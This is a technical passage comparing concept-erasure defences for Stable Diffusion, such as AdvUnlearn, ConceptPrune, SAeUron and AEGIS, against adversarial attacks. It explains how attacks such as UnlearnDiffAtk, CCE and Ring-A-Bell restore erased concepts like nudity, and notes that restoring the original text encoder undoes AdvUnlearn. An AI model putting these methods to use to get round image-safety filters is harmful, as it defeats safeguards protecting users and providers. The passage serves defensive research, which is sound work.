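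When Fan and colleagues erased the Imagenette objects from Stable Diffusion, the erased object was still recognisable in 0.18% of images with SalUn, 0.6% with ESD and 57% with Forget-Me-Not. On the same ten objects, Chavhan and colleagues measured 12.5% for ESD and 4.1% for Forget-Me-Not, which reverses the order of the two methods. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two groups must have used different settings or versions. We therefore can't tell from SalUn's 0.18% and ConceptPrune's 1.8% which of the two removes more.

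*Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight itself. This product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 1 scores 0.1, so Scissorhands would rank the first weight higher. SalUn would rank the second higher because it uses only the gradient.

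Scissorhands replaces the highest-scoring weights with random values, which Wu and Harandi compare to a targeted lobotomy. This also damages the model's other abilities, so a repair phase trains the whole model to do well on harmless data and badly on the target. During this phase, Scissorhands removes the part of any update that would improve the model on the target. DoCo's gradient surgery does the reverse and protects retention.

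Neither gradient method compares the target with a reference when it chooses weights. A weight that matters for every picture can therefore score highly, and the later training has to compensate for such choices. ConceptPrune has no later training, so it depends much more on choosing the right weights.

Wu and Harandi tested the removal of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated a thousand images from the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", and none contained detectable nudity. On the I2P prompts, the detector NudeNet flagged nine images for exposed female breasts, but seven were false alarms. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that erasure was sometimes incomplete and that balancing it against image quality remains difficult.

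The loss of quality appears serious on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. Scissorhands removed styles successfully in 95.84% of images, but a classifier then recognised the objects in only 43.27%. SalUn removed styles in 86.26% and kept the objects recognisable in 95.08%.

### Editing features instead of weights

If a neuron encodes several concepts, one remedy is to separate them before removing anything. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a vector of activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. The network is trained only to reconstruct vectors accurately, but because each vector is represented by only a few active features, many features come to represent something recognisable, such as butterflies or a brick-like style.

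SAeUron inserts a trained autoencoder after one of the U-Net's cross-attention blocks. To find the features for a concept, it compares shares of activity:

score = (feature's share on target images) − (feature's share on other images)

A feature with 30% of the total activity on butterfly images and 2% elsewhere scores 0.28, while one with 40% on both scores zero. ConceptPrune's comparison would select any neuron that scores even slightly higher with the concept than without it, whereas SAeUron keeps only features whose scores exceed a very high threshold. An average of 1.9 features per object was enough to tell the objects apart at most denoising steps.

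During generation, if one of these features is more active than its average over the validation images, SAeUron multiplies it by a negative number and by its average on the target images. For example, with a multiplier of −1 and an average of 2 on the target images, a value of 3 becomes −6. Instead of merely being switched off, the feature then pushes the picture away from the concept, much as ESD's reversed guidance does.

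On UnlearnCanvas, SAeUron removed styles in 96.76% of images and kept other styles recognisable in 98.70% and objects in 98.10%, the best balance of the ten methods compared. It did less well with objects, removing them in 84.23% of images while styles stayed recognisable in only 76.78%, compared with 99.59% for SalUn. The test favours SAeUron because its autoencoders were trained using prompts about the same 50 styles and 20 objects. Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy for content absent from the autoencoder's training data.

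This may be why SAeUron failed so badly in the brain-inspired paper. It removed all six target concepts from every image, but the average CLIP score on COCO captions dropped from 25.75 to 14.07, and after the removal of Van Gogh's style the classifier found none of five unrelated objects. The CLIP score was about equally low whichever concept SAeUron removed, which suggests that the inserted autoencoder, rather than the choice of features, spoiled the images, perhaps because the autoencoder didn't suit the model.

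Later work tries to improve the autoencoder's features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training term that pushes the activity patterns of different concepts apart.

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, stay closer to ConceptPrune. They also compare feed-forward layers under two prompts and build a mask from importance scores. But where ConceptPrune sets weights to zero, ActErase overwrites the activations inside the mask with average values recorded from harmless prompts:

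x_new = M · x_harmless + (1 − M) · x_target

In the worked row, suppose the first neuron has a value of 8 with the concept and 2 without it. Its weight of 0.5 then contributes 4 to the output. ConceptPrune reduces this contribution to 0, while ActErase would reduce it to 1, the normal amount for a harmless picture. ActErase should in principle disturb the rest of the image less. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it removed more nudity than ConceptPrune and had a slightly better FID. To erase several concepts, ActErase merges their masks and averages the replacement values where the masks overlap.

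ConceptPrune's change is stored in the weights file and adds no computation. SAeUron and ActErase do not change the image generator's weights, so a user can run the generator without them, as with SLD and SAFREE. SAeUron also slows generation by about 10%.

### Comparing the model with its resting state

The brain-inspired paper, from November 2026, introduces CeFlune, a method that searches for much larger units. These are whole weight matrices with their biases, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 264 of them. Neuroscientists locate a function in the brain by comparing activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune treats a prompt such as "parachute" as the task and the empty prompt as rest. At every denoising step, it records a number for each matrix that reflects how evenly activity is spread in the output compared with the input. It averages these numbers over 60 random seeds and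 selects the matrices whose task and rest curves show no significant correlation.

CeFlune then fine-tunes only the selected matrices. One term of its loss uses ESD's reversed guidance, and another pushes each matrix's response to the concept towards its resting response.

The selection rule is questionable, because noisy measurements can also produce a lack of significant correlation. The selected matrices also depend on the number of seeds. The overlap with the selection from all 60 seeds (shared matrices as a fraction of those in either set) was only 45% with 20 seeds and 83% with 50. But the rule is clearly better than random selection. Across six concepts, CeFlune kept the target out of 96.83% of images, compared with 67.11% when fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen matrices.

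The same paper compares four of these methods on removing parachutes. The unedited model had a CLIP score of 25.75 on COCO captions, and 23.5% of its images for parachute prompts showed no recognisable parachute.

| Method | Matrices affected | Share of the model's weights | Images without a parachute | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 184 | 40.31% | 82.0% | 26.16 |
| ConceptPrune | 16 | 0.09% | 93.5% | 25.34 |
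| SAeUron | 10 | 4.92% | 100% | 14.32 |
| CeFlune | 6 | 1.05% | 100% | 19.58 |

CeFlune's perfect removal with six matrices greatly reduced image quality, but parachutes were its worst case. Its CLIP score averaged 24.57 over all six concepts, compared with 25.56 for ConceptPrune, which kept the target out of 88.17% of images. ConceptPrune was weakest on Van Gogh's style (74.5%) and churches (76.0%). SalUn's average was close to ConceptPrune's on both measures, but removing nudity lowered its CLIP score to 23.05, while ConceptPrune's rose slightly to 25.94. On this evidence, ConceptPrune removes a little less than CeFlune and does less harm to ordinary pictures.

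CeFlune argues that once a concept has been located in the weights, fine-tuning them is better than pruning them. Different concepts, even from different categories, often lead to the same matrices, so zeroing those matrices could affect more than the target. Setting the selected matrices to zero instead of training them lowered removal from 96.83% to 87.50% and the CLIP score from 24.57 to 21.47. That is good evidence against zeroing whole matrices, but ConceptPrune removes only a few percent of the entries in each matrix it edits, and its higher CLIP score suggests that this finer pruning is much less destructive.

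## AdvUnlearn: training against prompts designed to bring the concept back

Most of the methods so far rely on prompts that a developer can write in advance, such as "naked" or "a cat in the style of Van Gogh". An attacker can search for other prompts, as UnlearnDiffAtk does. AdvUnlearn (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2024) runs a similar search during training. When it finds a prompt that brings the concept back, it trains the model to erase the concept under that prompt too. This is a form of adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers in which the classifier is trained on images altered to fool it.

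### The inner and outer steps

AdvUnlearn solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem looks for a prompt that defeats the current model:

c_adv = argmin over c′ near c of ‖ ε_θ(x_t, c′, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) ‖²

Here c is the concept's prompt, θ stands for the weights in training and θ* for the original weights. A good c′ makes the edited model predict what the original model predicted for the concept. The outer problem then changes the weights to erase the concept under that prompt:

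min over θ of L_ESD(θ, c_adv)

where L_ESD is the loss that ESD uses to steer the model away from the concept.

Suppose again that a noise guess is two numbers. The original model guesses (0.6, 0.3) for the concept, and ESD has moved the edited model's guess to (−0.2, 0.7). The squared distance between them is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so the plain prompt no longer produces the concept. But with an extra token in front of the prompt, the edited model might guess (0.55, 0.3), at a squared distance of 0.0025. The inner step finds this token, and the outer step trains the model on the prompt that contains it.

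AdvUnlearn puts one extra token, which doesn't have to be a real word, in front of the concept's name. The token's vector starts as random numbers, and AdvUnlearn adjusts it 30 times by gradient descent. It then updates the model once and starts a new search, because the update may have left other weaknesses or created new ones. Training repeats this cycle 1,000 times.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the concept's prompt with the learned vector, or adding the vector to the prompt's own vectors. UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR on nudity was 36.63% with replacement, 45.07% with addition and 21.13% with the vector placed in front of the prompt. FID hardly differed. UnlearnDiffAtk also places its tokens in front of the prompt, so the lower ASR may come partly from the similarity between the training attack and the test.

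### From ESD to AdvUnlearn

Zhang and colleagues developed the final design through a series of experiments on removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) are consistent with a test set of 142 prompts, so each prompt would account for about 0.7 percentage points.

| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
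| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn (with a retain set) | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn (with a retain set) | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Zhang and colleagues first added adversarial training to ESD and changed nothing else. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by about 30 points, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, and images for harmless prompts looked clearly less realistic. ESD's loss doesn't protect other content, and they suggest that the model can't also learn to resist adversarial prompts without damaging that content.

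They therefore added a retain set, a collection of harmless prompts for which the model should keep its original behaviour. The outer loss becomes

L = L_ESD(θ, c_adv) + γ · E[ ‖ ε_θ(x_t, r, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, r, t) ‖² ]

where r is a prompt from the retain set and γ sets the weight of the new term. This brought FID back down to 19.88 but raised the ASR to 64.79%. At that point, adversarial training had gained 12 prompts out of 142 over plain ESD and still had a worse FID, which is a poor return.

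Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net brought the big improvement, with an ASR of 21.13% and an FID of 19.34. Zhang and colleagues chose the encoder partly for practical reasons. It has fewer weights than the U-Net, so training converges sooner, and a developer can move the finished encoder to another model. They also cite earlier research that found the text encoder controls much of the visual content. Another reason is probably that a hostile prefix affects the picture only through the vectors the encoder produces, so a retrained encoder can turn many prefixes into harmless vectors before the U-Net receives them.

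Training the encoder without a retain set ruins the model, because every prompt passes through the encoder and ESD's loss has no term that preserves how it handles unrelated prompts such as "a clean white toilet". The attack success rate (ASR) falls to 3.52%, but this is not evidence of a good defence because image quality is also poor, with an FID of 59.10.

Zhang and colleagues don't report ESD on the text encoder with a retain set but without adversarial prompts, so the effect of those prompts on the final model is hard to isolate. ESD on the encoder had already reached an ASR of 3.52% without them. The best available evidence is a faster version of AdvUnlearn whose inner search takes one step instead of 30. Its ASR was 28.87%, so a stronger inner attack seems to help, but only by 11 prompts out of 142. The choice to train the text encoder may matter more than the adversarial training.

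### The 243 harmless prompts

The retain set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", with the objects taken from COCO. Each training iteration uses five of these prompts, chosen at random. They are meant to keep the model's general behaviour stable. Zhang and colleagues show sample pictures of things outside the set, such as a cassette player, that still look right.

The choice of prompts strongly affects the defence. GPT-4 first removed any that might lead to nudity, such as those that mention body parts or attractive clothing. Without this filter, the ASR was 38.03% instead of 21.13%, and FID was slightly better (18.85 against 19.34), probably because prompts that often lead to bare skin train the model to keep drawing it. Even after filtering, object names from ImageNet did worse than those from COCO, with an ASR of 45.07% for the same number of prompts. A developer who uses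 a slightly different list could therefore end up with a much weaker defence and see little change in the FID.

Raising the weight γ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score on COCO captions from 0.282 to 0.300, but it also increased the attack success rate from about 13% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity.

At that setting the CLIP score is 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the unedited model and 0.302 for ESD, a bigger loss than the FID suggests. SalUn has a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn on nudity (11.27%), but Zhang and colleagues reject it because it damages other pictures. Its FID of 33.62 supports that decision, but its CLIP score of 0.287 is almost the same as AdvUnlearn's. So AdvUnlearn's pictures look much better than SalUn's, though they follow their prompts only slightly more closely.

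### Styles and objects

AdvUnlearn seems to have more difficulty with nudity than with styles or objects. For Van Gogh's style and four objects, it did better than ESD on every measure in the table below, so that comparison showed no trade-off between robustness and image quality.

| Concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, AdvUnlearn | FID, ESD | FID, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 |
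| Church | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 21.40 | 17.78 |
| Tench | 48% | 4% | 18.12 | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 24.81 | 17.92 |

CLIP scores for these edits stayed between 0.305 and 0.308. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects, but resistance to nudity attacks kept improving as Zhang and colleagues trained more layers. A shallow change is probably not enough for nudity because many prompts lead to it without naming it, while a style or an object usually depends on a few words.

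After the edit, the model tends to drop the erased word and draw the rest of the prompt. For example, "garbage truck in a parking lot" produces a parking lot, and "baby tench in a pond" produces a human baby in a pond. The second image counts as a successful erasure under the detector, even though it isn't what a user would have wanted.

### Training time

The inner search makes AdvUnlearn slow. One iteration takes 78.57 seconds on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, so 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about one GPU-hour per concept, and UCE takes seconds. Twenty-two hours is manageable for a company that wants to remove nudity once, but removing 100 artists one after another would take about 90 days on the same GPU.

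The fast version replaces the 30 attack steps with one:

δ = δ_0 − α · sign(∇L_atk)

Here δ_0 is the random starting vector, L_atk is the inner loss and α is the step size. The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every entry of the vector moves by the same amount, up or down. This cuts an iteration to 12.13 seconds and the whole run to about 3.4 hours, but ASR rises from 21.13% to 28.87% and FID from 19.34 to 19.92. That looks like a reasonable trade-off for a developer with many concepts to remove.

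### Moving the text encoder to other models

Because AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, a developer can train the encoder once and put it into other models that use the same kind. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to resist nudity attacks, then tried it without further training in three other models, including the customised image generators DreamShaper and Protogen.

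| Model | ASR, original encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, original encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |

The transfer to Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked very well, as expected for a close relative of version 1.4. The other two transfers worked much less well. On DreamShaper, the attack still succeeded most of the time (61.27% ASR), and FID got worse by more than 4 points. The encoder learned to produce vectors that one particular U-Net turns into harmless images, and a U-Net with different training may respond to them differently.

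The ease of swapping text encoders also helps an attacker. AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can put the original text encoder back and recover exactly the unedited model, including its ability to generate nudity. When the weights are public, this is about as easy as removing the safety checker. AdvUnlearn therefore makes more sense for a service that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text from its users.

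### Attacks that use vectors instead of words

AdvUnlearn does worst against CCE ("circumventing concept erasure"), an attack that runs textual inversion on pictures of the erased concept and inserts the resulting vector into an ordinary prompt. For nudity, CCE succeeded 39.44% of the time, almost twice as often as UnlearnDiffAtk, the strongest of four attacks limited to real tokens.

The gap is larger for the concepts on which AdvUnlearn had looked almost perfect. CCE raised the ASR from 2% to 28% for Van Gogh, from 4% to 24% for tench and from 14% to 48% for parachutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space, since a vector, unlike a word, can take any value. They add that textual inversion can teach a model to draw objects that were not in its training data. If so, in some of CCE's successes the model may have relearned the object from the attacker's pictures rather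 than retained it.

Training on nearby attacks evidently gives AdvUnlearn only partial protection against distant ones such as CCE. Both CCE and AdvUnlearn's inner step work with free vectors, but the inner step adjusts a single vector 30 times next to the concept's name, while CCE can settle anywhere that matches the pictures.

### RACE, Receler, RECE, STEREO and AEGIS

RACE reduces the computation needed for the inner search by attacking one randomly chosen denoising step instead of optimising over the whole generation process. Kim, Min and Yang (2024) found that such an attack is enough to bring back an erased concept. RACE adds a small change δ to the concept's vectors c, with every entry between −0.1 and 0.1, and optimises it over 10 steps. It then trains the U-Net to respond to c + δ with the target that ESD would use for c itself. When Kim and colleagues also used c + δ in the target,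 FID was worse, at 33.12 instead of 25.16.

For nudity, RACE lowered the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk from 80% to 47%, while FID rose from 18.88 to 25.16. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' result for adversarial training on the U-Net without a retain set. RACE worked better for Van Gogh's style, where the ASR fell from 36% to 4% and FID rose only from 19.16 to 20.65. It barely helped with violence (79% to 68%) and illegal acts (85% to 80%). Kim and colleagues suspect that the keywords are the cause, because "illegal act" describes the pictures poorly. That seems plausible, and poor keywords would limit any method in this family, since the inner search starts from the developer's keyword.

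Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested the remaining methods on nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD and UCE are there for comparison.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.24% | 87.94% | 69.72% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| UCE | 79.58% | 93.62% | 33.10% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
| Receler | 64.79% | 65.49% | 20.42% | 17.26 | 0.297 |
| RECE | 72.54% | 87.32% | 13.38% | 17.61 | 0.294 |
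| STEREO | 14.08% | 45.77% | 7.04% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| AEGIS | 8.45% | 12.06% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |

*Receler* (2023), which predates AdvUnlearn, leaves the original weights unchanged. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes it as inserting small networks after the cross-attention layers. These networks are trained with adversarial prompts and a term that confines the erasure to the concept's region of the image. In Li and colleagues' tests, Receler resisted Ring-A-Bell far better than ESD did, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it almost two-thirds of the time.

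RECE, from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), gives UCE an inner step that needs no gradient descent. After UCE has changed the cross-attention matrices from W_old to W_new, RECE asks which vector c′ would now produce the keys and values that the concept used to have. Ordinary algebra gives the answer:

c′ = ( Σ W_newᵀ W_new )⁻¹ · ( Σ W_newᵀ W_old ) · c

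where the sums run over the matrices. In the earlier two-dimensional example, W_old left every vector unchanged, and UCE produced a matrix with rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 1) to remove the concept at (1, 0). The formula gives c′ = (1.25, −0.75), and the edited matrix indeed turns this vector back into (1, 0). RECE then applies UCE again to remove c′, and it can repeat the process. An added penalty on the length of c′ keeps the vector small. RECE cut the success of Ring-A-Bell from UCE's 33.10% to 13.38% but lowered that of UnlearnDiffAtk by only 7 points. Removing the vectors that the algebra finds apparently leaves plenty of others for an attacker with access to the whole model.

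*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes STEREO as having two separate steps. It first finds vectors that bring the concept back, then erases the concept with the help of an anchor. Its main strength is against attacks like CCE. *SuMa* (2025) reports that RACE remains vulnerable to CCE, whereas STEREO withstands it but loses some image quality. The table is consistent with this, as STEREO has a low ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk and the lowest CLIP score of the six methods.

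AEGIS, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, also changes what the model moves away from. Li and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's noise predictions for "nudity" and four related words. ESD moved the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" a long way, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" much less. They suspected that adversarial prompts exploit the middle of this group of words, which a single keyword can miss. AEGIS therefore replaces the word in ESD's target with a learned vector, c′. The original model responds to c′ much as both it and the edited model respond to "nudity".

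This change seems to account for most of the reduction in ASR. When Li and colleagues added it to plain ESD, the ASR fell from 76.05% to 26.06%. When they removed it from AEGIS, which also trains on adversarial prompts, the ASR rose from 8.45% to 52.11%.

AEGIS has no retain set. Instead, it penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones, and uses the same projection as DoCo to remove conflicts between this penalty and the erasure. Li and colleagues argue that a small list of prompts can't represent everything a model knows, but replacing the penalty with a retain set of COCO prompts changed little, giving an ASR of 9.93% and an FID of 18.15. The penalty's main advantage may be that developers don't have to compile and filter a list of prompts.

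Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, which trains the U-Net, because the other methods in their comparison also work on the U-Net. AEGIS still does better on nudity than the stronger text-encoder version, with an ASR of 8.45% against 21.13% and an FID of 17.43 against 19.34. Both have an ASR of 6% for churches, and AdvUnlearn does better on Van Gogh's style, at 2% against 12%. AEGIS was also less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk brought nudity back 26.76% of the time.

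## The four methods compared on the same tests across papers

None of the papers that introduced Forget-Me-Not, DoCo, ConceptPrune and AdvUnlearn compares all four. Each group chose its own concepts, measures and version of Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Nudity | Styles | Objects | People and characters | Base model | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | Four pairs of pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stable Diffusion (2.1 for nudity) | Memorization Score, CLIP score, sample pictures |
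| DoCo | One bar chart | Three painters | Sample pictures only | Three characters, two athletes | Stable Diffusion, version not given | CLIP score, CLIP accuracy, FID, face distance |
| ConceptPrune | I2P and three attacks | Five painters | Ten Imagenette classes | Gender only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Detector and classifier counts, ASR, FID, CLIP score |
| AdvUnlearn | Five attacks | Van Gogh | Four Imagenette classes | No | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ASR, FID, CLIP score |

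UnlearnDiffAtk is the only attack tested on three of the four methods. Chavhan and colleagues used it on ConceptPrune, Zhang and colleagues used it on AdvUnlearn, and both papers include results for Forget-Me-Not. Wu and colleagues report no attacks on DoCo.

### Results under UnlearnDiffAtk

The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Removed concept | Forget-Me-Not (ConceptPrune paper) | Forget-Me-Not (AdvUnlearn paper) | ConceptPrune | AdvUnlearn |
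|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 97.9% | 97.89% | 64.8% | 21.13% |
| Van Gogh's style | 56% | 52% | 2% | 2% |
| Church | 96% | 96% | 22.2% | 6% |
| Parachute | 100% | 100% | 34% | 14% |
| Tench | 100% | 100% | 10.4% | 4% |
| Garbage truck | 98% | 100% | 0% | 8% |

AdvUnlearn has the lowest rate for four of the six concepts, ConceptPrune has the lowest for garbage trucks, and the two tie on Van Gogh. Forget-Me-Not has much higher rates for all six.

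Zhang's group introduced the attack in *To Generate or Not?* (2023). The attacker adds noise to a picture of the removed concept and searches for a few tokens to put in front of the prompt, five for nudity and three for styles and objects. The search minimises the ordinary training loss on that picture by adjusting these tokens instead of the model's weights. If the edited model can predict the noise well with some prompt, it can probably draw the concept from that prompt. For unsafe content, the attack took about 26 minutes per prompt on one GPU, or roughly 62 hours for 142 prompts, which may be why the test sets are small.

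A prompt also counts as a successful attack if it produces the concept without any extra tokens. *To Generate or Not?* found that, with no attack, Forget-Me-Not still drew the erased object for 52% of church prompts, 46% of parachute prompts, 42% of tench prompts and 40% of garbage truck prompts, while ESD's rates were between 2% and 14%. Much of Forget-Me-Not's poor score on objects therefore comes from weak removal, which the attack makes worse. For Van Gogh's style, most of the score comes from the attack, which raised Forget-Me-Not's rate from 10% to 56%.

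P4D, the other attack in that paper, gave almost the same results for Forget-Me-Not, with success rates of 97.89% on nudity, 54% on Van Gogh and 96% to 100% on the objects. On prompts for violence and illegal activity, the two attacks succeeded against Forget-Me-Not 84% to 88% of the time and against ESD only slightly less often, at 81% to 86%.

### Where the baselines come from

Joining results from two papers is safer if both ran some of the same methods and got similar scores. At first sight, the ConceptPrune and AdvUnlearn papers meet both conditions. ESD's rate on nudity is 76.1% in the first and 73.24% in the second. Its rates on churches are identical (60%), and those on parachutes, garbage trucks and Van Gogh differ by 2 to 4 points. The largest difference is for tench, at 36% and 48%.

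This agreement is limited evidence because the results are not fully independent. The ConceptPrune paper's UnlearnDiffAtk figures for ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Concept Ablation and SLD match those in *To Generate or Not?* after rounding. Both papers give 77% for Concept Ablation on Van Gogh, which the stated 50 prompts cannot produce, so Chavhan and colleagues seem to have copied these results. *To Generate or Not?* also shares seven of its eight authors with AdvUnlearn, so the agreement mostly shows that one group could roughly repeat its own measurements.

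UCE on nudity is a better check. *To Generate or Not?* could not reproduce UCE's nudity removal and left it out, so Chavhan and colleagues presumably measured their 93.2% themselves. Zhang and colleagues later reported 79.58%. The gap of almost 14 points gives a rough idea of how much two groups' results can differ when they run the same attack on the same method.

The copied baselines also use Stable Diffusion 1.4, while ConceptPrune's own results use version 1.5. That difference probably matters little, since AdvUnlearn's text encoder resisted the attack about as well on version 1.5 as on 1.4.

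AdvUnlearn's lead on nudity does depend on retraining the text encoder, because the version that trains the U-Net only matched ConceptPrune's 64.8%.

DoCo can't be placed in this comparison indirectly through ESD either. After each method removed Van Gogh's style, CLIP accuracy for that style was 31.08% with DoCo and 33.58% with ESD, so the two look similar under ordinary prompts. But that is weak evidence that they resist attacks equally well. In *To Generate or Not?*, ESD and Concept Ablation still produced Van Gogh's style for 2% and 12% of ordinary prompts, and those rates rose to 32% and 77% under UnlearnDiffAtk.

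### Sample sizes and error margins

A success rate measured on a few dozen prompts is only an estimate. For a rate p and n prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

*To Generate or Not?* reports 142 nudity prompts, and the main results fit this number. AdvUnlearn's 21.13% is 30 of 142, and ConceptPrune's 64.8% is 92 of 142. The margins of error are about 7 and 8 points, so the ranges are 14% to 28% for AdvUnlearn and 57% to 73% for ConceptPrune. The 44-point gap is also about three times as large as the disagreement over UCE. AdvUnlearn therefore very likely resists this attack on nudity better than ConceptPrune does.

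Chavhan and colleagues report 93.2% for UCE and 73.8% for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 142, so they may not have used all 142 every time. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even with 50 prompts, ConceptPrune's margin of error would be only about 13 points.

*Empty SPACE* and *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) also use 142 prompts for nudity, but *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses 88, with five images for each. Images from the same prompt are likely to resemble each other, so these 440 images carry less information than 440 images from separate prompts would.

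The tests on styles and objects use about 50 prompts per concept, so the 2% rate for Van Gogh is one success in 50 for both ConceptPrune and AdvUnlearn. The formula is unreliable with so few successes, but an exact calculation gives a range from almost 0% to nearly 11%, so the methods are tied. ConceptPrune's rate rises to 24% if Van Gogh only has to be among the classifier's top three guesses out of 129 styles. Zhang and colleagues don't report this figure for AdvUnlearn, so the tie might not hold under the looser rule.

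ConceptPrune's rates of 22.2% for churches and 10.4% for tench can't come from 50 prompts, which would give multiples of 2%. The largest sets of fewer than 50 prompts that fit are 45 for churches (10 successes) and 48 for tench (5 successes). Chavhan and colleagues may have left out prompts from which Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed to draw the object. The last column below gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally robust.

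| Removed object | ConceptPrune | AdvUnlearn | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 10 of 45 (inferred) | 3 of 50 | 3% |
| Parachute | 17 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 3% |
| Tench | 5 of 48 (inferred) | 2 of 50 | 26% |
| Garbage truck | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 12% |

ConceptPrune's lead on garbage trucks and AdvUnlearn's lead on tench could easily be due to chance. The gaps on churches and parachutes, 16 and 20 points, are less likely to be chance, but they are not much larger than the 14-point difference between the two groups' results for UCE. AdvUnlearn is probably somewhat more robust on objects overall, with an average rate of 8% against about 17% for ConceptPrune, but the evidence is much weaker than for nudity.

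### Two versions of Forget-Me-Not

The papers give opposite impressions of how much Forget-Me-Not damages ordinary pictures. When Chavhan and colleagues used it to remove artists' styles, average FID rose from 14.5 to 20.9, the worst result of the five methods they compared. When Zhang and colleagues used it, FID was 16.59 after they removed Van Gogh and 16.86 after they removed nudity, compared with 16.70 for the unedited model.

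Chavhan and colleagues computed FID from 30,000 captions and Zhang and colleagues from 10,000. The different caption counts probably explain part of the difference between the two starting values, but they are unlikely to explain why one group measured an increase of 6.4 and the other almost none.

The more likely explanation is that the groups ran Forget-Me-Not at different strengths, since the method has no stopping rule and each group had to choose the strength itself. After removal, the classifier recognised only 2% of churches in Chavhan and colleagues' experiments, compared with 52% in *To Generate or Not?*. The latter paper also used only prompts from which the unedited model drew the object, but that alone is unlikely to account for a gap of 50 points. The CLIP scores also fit this explanation. With styles removed, the score (times 100) fell from 31.3 to 29.8 in the ConceptPrune paper,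 but only from 31.1 to 30.9 in the AdvUnlearn paper.

This makes the ConceptPrune paper's comparison somewhat unfair to Forget-Me-Not. The poor FID comes from a strong edit by Chavhan and colleagues, while the poor attack results seem to come from the other group's weak edit. The strongly edited model might have resisted UnlearnDiffAtk better.

### Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and the ActErase retest

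Chavhan and colleagues also tested nudity removal with the published prompts from Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. These prompts are the same for every model, so they test a weaker attacker than UnlearnDiffAtk does. In January 2026, Sun and colleagues repeated both tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for their ActErase paper. Chavhan's group reported the percentage drop in nude images, while Sun's group reported the percentage that remained relative to the unedited model. Subtracting the drop from 100% makes the two comparable. The ranges cover three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts.

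| Nude images remaining | Ring-A-Bell (Chavhan) | Ring-A-Bell (Sun) | MMA-Diffusion (Chavhan) | MMA-Diffusion (Sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 94.4% | – | 46.4% | – |
| ESD | 47.2% | 50.0–66.7% | 12.7% | 53.7% |
| UCE | 32.4% | 62.1–74.7% | 36.7% | 66.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 14.8% | 14.1–22.5% | 4.4% | 3.3% |

ConceptPrune did about as well when another group retested it, but ESD and UCE did considerably worse, so the size of ConceptPrune's lead over them is uncertain. Under the MMA-Diffusion attack, ESD left about three times as many nude images as ConceptPrune in the original paper and about sixteen times as many in the retest. Forget-Me-Not removed almost nothing under the Ring-A-Bell attack.

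The rest of the ActErase comparison also covers nudity. It adds STEREO and TRCE, another two-stage training method, but does not include Forget-Me-Not, DoCo or AdvUnlearn. The CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

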